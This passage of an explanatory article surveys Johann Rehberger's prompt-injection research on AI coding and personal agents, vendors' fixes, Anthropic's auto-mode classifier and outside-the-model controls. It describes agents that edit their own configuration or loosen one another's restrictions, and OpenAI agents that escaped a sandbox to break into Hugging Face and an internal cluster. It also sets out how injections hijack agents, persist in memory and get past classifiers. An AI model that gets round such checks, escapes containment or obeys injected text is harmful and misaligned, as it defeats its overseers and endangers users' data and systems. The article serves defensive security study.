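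Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk had also reported the problem to Microsoft. Rehberger found related faults in Amp and Kiro, which could edit their own configuration to gain further powers. Willison (2025) later described Rehberger's finding that coding agents on the same computer could loosen one another's restrictions, even if each could no longer change its own.

heise online's *39C3* reports Rehberger's view that the vendors' fixes could not be evaded by slightly rewording an injection. A fix can still miss another route to the same harm. In November 2025 a researcher announced a bypass of the Copilot fix and a further update from Microsoft, in a post that Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* quotes. GitHub's researcher Michael Stepankin, quoted by The Stack, wrote that better models might eventually need fewer user confirmations, but that for now people had to monitor what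 the models did.

The series ended with AgentHopper, a self-spreading program that Rehberger built to test whether one injection could work on different agents and pass from one programmer to another through shared code. It combined four flaws, one each in Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro, that let an attacker run programs. All four flaws were present at the same time for a few weeks, and the vendors had fixed them by the time he published.

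In the demonstration, the infection passed between code repositories that Rehberger controlled. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* explains that he added a safety switch, so the program needed his approval before altering each one. The experiment showed that a single attack could exploit flaws in competing products, even though each vendor had handled its own flaws as a separate problem. It did not measure how quickly such a program would spread among real programmers, who might notice the changes or have protections in place. Rehberger recommended requiring a passphrase for the keys that authorize code changes and setting rules that prevent direct changes to important code. These are ordinary precautions that work regardless of what text the model has read.

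### How vendors responded

The companies that received Rehberger's reports responded very differently.

| Product | Reported | Vendor's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13 March 2025 | All Hands AI acknowledged the report on 30 March but did not answer a follow-up in June | No fix reported after more than 140 days |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Cognition acknowledged the reports within days, then did not answer questions about a fix | No fix reported after more than 120 days |
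| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | Anthropic rated the flaw high severity | Fixed on 6 June |
| Google Jules (invisible text) | 26 May 2025 | Google had accepted the underlying Gemini flaw as a valid bug in February 2024 | Apparently unfixed in mid-August 2025 |
| ChatGPT Codex | 10 June 2025 | OpenAI closed the report the same day as "Not Applicable" | No change to the ready-made list by August |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June 2025 | Microsoft was already tracking the flaw | Fixed on 12 August |
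| Amazon Q Developer (file search) | 4 July 2025 | Amazon fixed the flaw without announcing it and declined to give it a CVE number | Fixed on 17 July; public advisory in October |

Willison suggests that vendors mostly left flaws open when fixing them would have made the product much less useful. Anthropic and Amazon could change a list of exempt commands without removing a major feature, whereas Devin is useful partly because it can browse and run programs unsupervised. His suggestion does not explain why Cognition stopped answering messages. A vendor can also offer internet access and let customers restrict it to particular addresses, as OpenAI does with Codex.

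A vendor may also fix a flaw without telling its customers. Amazon asked Rehberger to delay publication so that it could assign a CVE number, then decided not to assign one, saying that the attack required an already compromised system. Rehberger did not understand this explanation, because his demonstration began with a programmer asking about a file. Google had not removed invisible characters before they reached its Gemini models. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that newer models followed instructions written in these characters more often than the models he had tested in 2024, so the unfixed flaw had become more dangerous.

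Google released Antigravity, a programming tool with a built-in agent, in November 2025. Google had based it on code licensed from Windsurf, and Rehberger checked whether it still had the flaws he had reported to Windsurf that May. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five problems, including leaks he had already found in Windsurf. By default, the model decided whether a command was safe enough to run without approval, and Antigravity had no approval step for MCP tools. After researchers began reporting problems, Google published a list of known issues that included data leaks and the running of hostile code, as Willison (2025) noted. Google said it was working on fixes.

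Later reports show that Antigravity has changed since those tests. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) reports three further flaws, which Google had fixed by February, and two issues that Google left alone because it did not think they crossed a security boundary. *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (OECD, 2026) reports that Google also fixed a flaw in a file-search tool that let an injection escape the product's sandbox. Most of the other products Rehberger tested in 2025 have probably changed too.

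### Injected prompts as malware

In his talk "Your Agent Works for Me Now" on 4 March 2026, Rehberger argued that some injections had become complex enough to be called malware. He used the term promptware for prompts written to act like malicious software. The abstract, in Thinkst's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), states that new AI systems keep reintroducing known flaws, even ones with simple fixes, and that insecure default settings leave users responsible for protecting themselves, a complaint that Antigravity illustrates.

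In this account, the injection only gives an attacker a way in. The instructions that follow can remain in an agent's memory or files and make the agent contact the attacker for new orders and carry out a series of tasks. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes a related model that begins when the hostile text enters the system. That model covers the stages of a whole campaign, while Rehberger's AI kill chain explains how a single injection leads to an action.

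In one set of demonstrations, Rehberger showed attacks that take effect after a delay. Google had made Gemini disable certain tools while it was reading untrusted material, but he found that this protection could fail later in the conversation. According to a summary of the talk's transcript, also called *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), Google's security staff reproduced the problem. He still considered the control a step in the right direction. He also showed a false memory planted in Microsoft's Copilot for businesses. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in December, which he presented as evidence that reporting flaws can work. He also showed that a document could alter a personalization setting in ChatGPT, but OpenAI classified this as a guardrail issue, not a security flaw.

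The talk's largest demonstration was Agent Commander, a server that sends instructions to hijacked agents. Rehberger tested it on three personal agents, including OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as open-source software that runs on a user's computer and acts without waiting for a request. When OpenClaw was set up to process incoming messages, a malicious email could hijack it without the user opening anything. The injection added instructions to a routine that OpenClaw repeats every 30 minutes by default, so the agent kept returning to the server.

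In the Claude Computer Use attack, Rehberger needed a hostile program to control the machine. With Agent Commander, he could type a request in ordinary language, such as for a picture of the user's inbox, and the agent worked out how to do it with the tools it already had. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* argues that attackers will therefore need less technical skill. Security software that looks only for malicious programs may also miss these attacks, so Rehberger advises companies to log the prompts their agents receive.

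The attacker's control was unreliable, though. Some hijacked agents followed only part of their instructions. One eventually ignored the planted routine, and another discovered it while summarizing its notes for the day. Rehberger gives no success rate. He found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was better at catching attacks, but after some testing he could reliably get past it. The NanoClaw agent did not specify a model, so its software defaulted to what he believed was a much older version of Claude, which was easy to attack.

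## Can a model's own defences be trusted? Rehberger's argument and the measured evidence

Newer models resist more of Rehberger's attacks than older ones, and vendors have added filters and classifiers around the models. Rehberger argues that an application's security must not depend on these defences. In August 2026 Anthropic published detailed measurements suggesting that such a defence can work very well.

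### Why Rehberger distrusts model output

Rehberger starts from the fact that a model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. In July 2024, he tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank a developer's instructions above other text. He concluded, in a post that Willison quotes, that "system instructions are still not a security boundary".

Imperfect separation would matter less if failures came at random, but an attacker can search for them. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless, because the attacker needs only one that gets through. Rehberger makes a similar case in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper written with researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities. He and his co-authors note that attackers repeatedly evaded the defences built into image classifiers. Attackers later got past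 language models trained to respect markers around untrusted text, and past filters that look for embedded instructions. They conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade model-based defences of this kind. The record supports this conjecture but can't prove that future defences will fail.

They conclude that developers should treat a model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The program may request anything, but a separate component, called a reference monitor, checks each request against a fixed policy before it takes effect. In the SpAIware attack, for example, such a policy would have stopped a web page from writing to ChatGPT's memory, even if the page had persuaded the model to try. They don't want a second language model as the monitor, because an attacker could mislead that one too.

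The argument holds even without an attacker. In a podcast interview, *How prompt injection attacks work* (1P_nick, 2026), Rehberger said that a hallucination or poisoned training data could lead an agent to take the same harmful action as an injection. Limiting what the agent can reach protects against all three.

Writing the policy is the hard part. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new task each time, in ordinary language, and may need further permissions halfway through. The position paper offers no reliable way to turn an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" into a rule that software can enforce. Tracking where data came from is also difficult. A model mixes all its inputs, so the software has to assume that any output might contain any of them, and it soon ends up treating everything as sensitive.

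### The Challenger analogy

In his December 2025 essay "The Normalization of Deviance in AI", Rehberger asked why companies rely on model output anyway. The title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organization comes to treat departures from safe practice as normal. She used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The O-rings, seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had eroded on earlier flights that returned safely. NASA compared new evidence each time with what it had accepted the time before, so its standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. Engineers warned that the seals might fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them because of the launch schedule and the earlier successes, according to the U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*.

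Rehberger sees the same drift in AI. An agent acts on untrusted text, nothing goes wrong, and the company drops a human check because "it worked last time". He writes that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The security writer Bruce Schneier had already applied Vaughan's idea to computer security in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016).

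Some of the best evidence for such a drift comes from a vendor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules exempting some commands from approval, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These figures describe users, but Rehberger's charge is mainly against vendors. He also lacks the access Vaughan had to NASA's internal decisions, and sees only the products and the vendors' replies to his reports.

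The analogy also understates the problem in some ways. The O-rings came back visibly damaged, so NASA had warnings from its own flights, but a successful injection may leave no sign the vendor would notice. Unlike cold weather, attackers look for weak software and may wait until agents hold something worth stealing. A record without known incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a shuttle.

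In another respect the comparison is too harsh. The shuttle's crew could not survive the failure of that seal, but a hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow. A company that has limited those permissions can reasonably accept that some injections will succeed. Rehberger's criticism applies to companies that relax their checks without first limiting the damage an injection can do.

### How auto mode works

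Anthropic built auto mode in response to users who approve almost everything. It hands routine approvals to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defence. One scans the material Claude reads and adds a warning if it looks like an injection. The other uses a classifier to check Claude's riskier actions, including most commands. Claude can read files and edit the user's project without this check. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files Claude has read or Claude's explanations. Text in a poisoned page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks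 three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

This design answers part of Rehberger's objection to using one model to guard another, because the second model has not read the attacker's text. An attacker has to steer Claude into an action that the second model will accept as what the user wanted.

### People against the classifier

To compare auto mode's classifier with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 910 commands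 that testers approved, the classifier blocked 800 and missed 110. It also missed six that testers stopped.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The study also compared the classifier with people clicking through requests, and a careful reviewer would do better. But the gap is so large that neither limitation is likely to reverse the result. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every few steps, but he pointed to the 11% it missed and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's prompt injection results.

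The classifier also missed cases in other tests. According to Anthropic's earlier account, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data. The safety company Apollo Research later spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

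Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in the kind of work they were doing may explain some of the gap.

### What zero in 720 shows

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection itself, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each scenario hid instructions in material the agent would read, to make it steal data, commit fraud or cause similar harm. Trajectory Labs ran every scenario ten times against each model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable review mode, 5.83% succeeded, so weak attacks alone don't explain the Claude results.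 OpenAI has since updated that mode.

If all 720 attempts at an attack fail, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. This is the usual 95% upper bound, assuming each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of no successes in *n* attempts, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equals 5%. At a 0.4% success rate, an attacker who reached 1,000 agents could expect to hijack about four.

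But the 720 attempts were not independent, because each scenario ran ten times. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails again, the repeats add little information, so the test is closer to 72 trials and the upper bound is about 4%. The right bound probably lies between this one and the one for 720 independent attempts, depending on how much the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those that Trajectory Labs chose, and more repetitions would not show how the agent responds to other kinds.

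The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode itself contributes. With permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Nearly all the resistance therefore came from the models, not the classifier. This is an impressive result for training, which Rehberger considers an unreliable defence. However, the attacks had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and his argument concerns attackers who adapt to the system they are attacking.

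### The counterexample

On 26 August 2026 Rehberger published an attack that made Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, execute hostile code in three of five runs. Two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. But the results show that the zero success rate in Anthropic's test does not extend to every attack.

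Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. It replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and network access control. Rehberger found this hard to reconcile with the publicity given to the 0% result. Crosley thought the reply was honest but that Anthropic should not have marketed the number as a property of the product. Anthropic had said in its announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk, but in its reply it went further and largely accepted Rehberger's view of where security has to come from.

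Willison (2026) added a correction on 30 August, after a reader pointed out that this was not a classic prompt injection. Claude had never followed malicious instructions from the website, and the harm came from the environment it was working in. The case therefore does not contradict the Trajectory Labs result, which measured injections, but it supports the broader claim that the surrounding software must limit harm whatever the cause, because a filter looking for hostile instructions would have found none.

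### Four controls outside the model

Rehberger's post on auto mode recommends four precautions for coding agents that run unattended:

- Run the agent in a sandbox, so that hostile code can reach only what is inside. NVIDIA explains why the operating system should enforce this. An agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't see or control what a program launched by that command does next.
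- Restrict network access, so that a hijacked agent can neither download an attacker's program nor send data out.
- Keep passwords and keys away from the agent, since it can't leak what it never had. In the August interview, Rehberger suggested using a separate program that makes the request on the agent's behalf and supplies the password. The interview's host, 1Password, sells password software and had just launched a similar feature for Claude.
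- Monitor the agent, because the other controls may have gaps and the agent may be unable to repair the damage. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup.

These controls have drawbacks. Anthropic points out that a sandbox needs configuring for each new capability, and that anything requiring network access weakens the isolation. Crosley cites a related argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green that an agent needing outside information must have some way to get it, and that something still has to judge what passes through.

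Sandboxes also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards disabled, escaped their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The paper attributes the escape to the sandbox's implementation, because the shared service could make internet requests for the agents and let supposedly separate runs communicate.

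That defence is open to abuse, since anyone can excuse a failed sandbox by saying it should have been built better. The paper's stronger argument is that removing a permission gives assurances that retraining a model does not. If the enforcement works, the agent loses that route whatever text it reads, and everything engineers blocked before stays blocked.

### Attacks in the wild

Rehberger's demonstrations show what attackers could do, and in 2026 Google researchers looked for evidence that attackers were doing it. They searched public web pages saved by Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They matched the pages against known patterns of injected text, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Many of the matches came from articles about prompt injection,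 according to Google's own report.

SecurityWeek reported that the remaining injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. A small number tried to steal data. Google did not find many advanced attacks, such as those security researchers had published in 2025, and inferred that attackers had "yet not productionized this research at scale", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

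In the August interview, Rehberger summarized this study by saying that many websites are now "polluted" with hostile instructions, which sounds more alarming than Google's own conclusion. But the scan used an archive of public pages, so it did not cover private emails or shared documents, which carried several of his attacks. It also left out social media, and a search for known patterns would miss new ones.

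A more serious case, known as Clinejection, involved the coding agent Cline. Its developers used an AI system to sort GitHub issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use an issue's title to hijack this system, which had permission to run commands. The system also shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions of Cline, so the attacker could then steal the publishing credentials. Khan tested the flaw only on a copy of the project, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database.

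On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline. It installed the personal agent OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent and stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. According to Plushcap's *Cline post mortem*, Cline's investigation traced the vulnerability to the prompt injection flaw and found that the release had delivered no malicious code. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the credential.

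Rehberger regards Clinejection as a real-world example of the attacks he described in the Month of AI Bugs. Separating the system that sorted issues from the one that published software would have blocked the route Khan found, even if the model had still followed the instructions in the issue title. The harm fell well short of the "challenger disaster for coding agents security" that Willison had predicted for 2026, but an attacker with the same access could have distributed something much worse than OpenClaw.

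### Rehberger's outlook and influence

Rehberger expects models to become harder to deceive. In the interview, published six days before his attack on auto mode, he compared agents to self-driving cars, which he thinks are probably already safer than human drivers. By the same logic, agents should eventually become harder to trick than people. The tester study gives this some support, since a classifier detected dangerous commands far more often than people who were clicking through requests. But Rehberger said that attackers, unlike roads, adapt to their targets. He described himself as optimistic but not completely convinced.

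His work has reached many programmers through Willison, who has tagged 19 posts with Rehberger's name and calls him "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today". It has also entered academic research. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardening a single model is useful but often insufficient. The 2026 position paper analyses eleven real attacks, at least nine of them from Rehberger's research. He co-wrote both papers, so they show collaboration with academics more than independent endorsement.

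Others have reached similar conclusions. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* advises companies to assume that attackers will get in and to contain the damage with controls outside the model. Gavish (2026), of Google, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the flaw is not one "you 'solve' and move on". Willison said he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code, but he still resolved to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.
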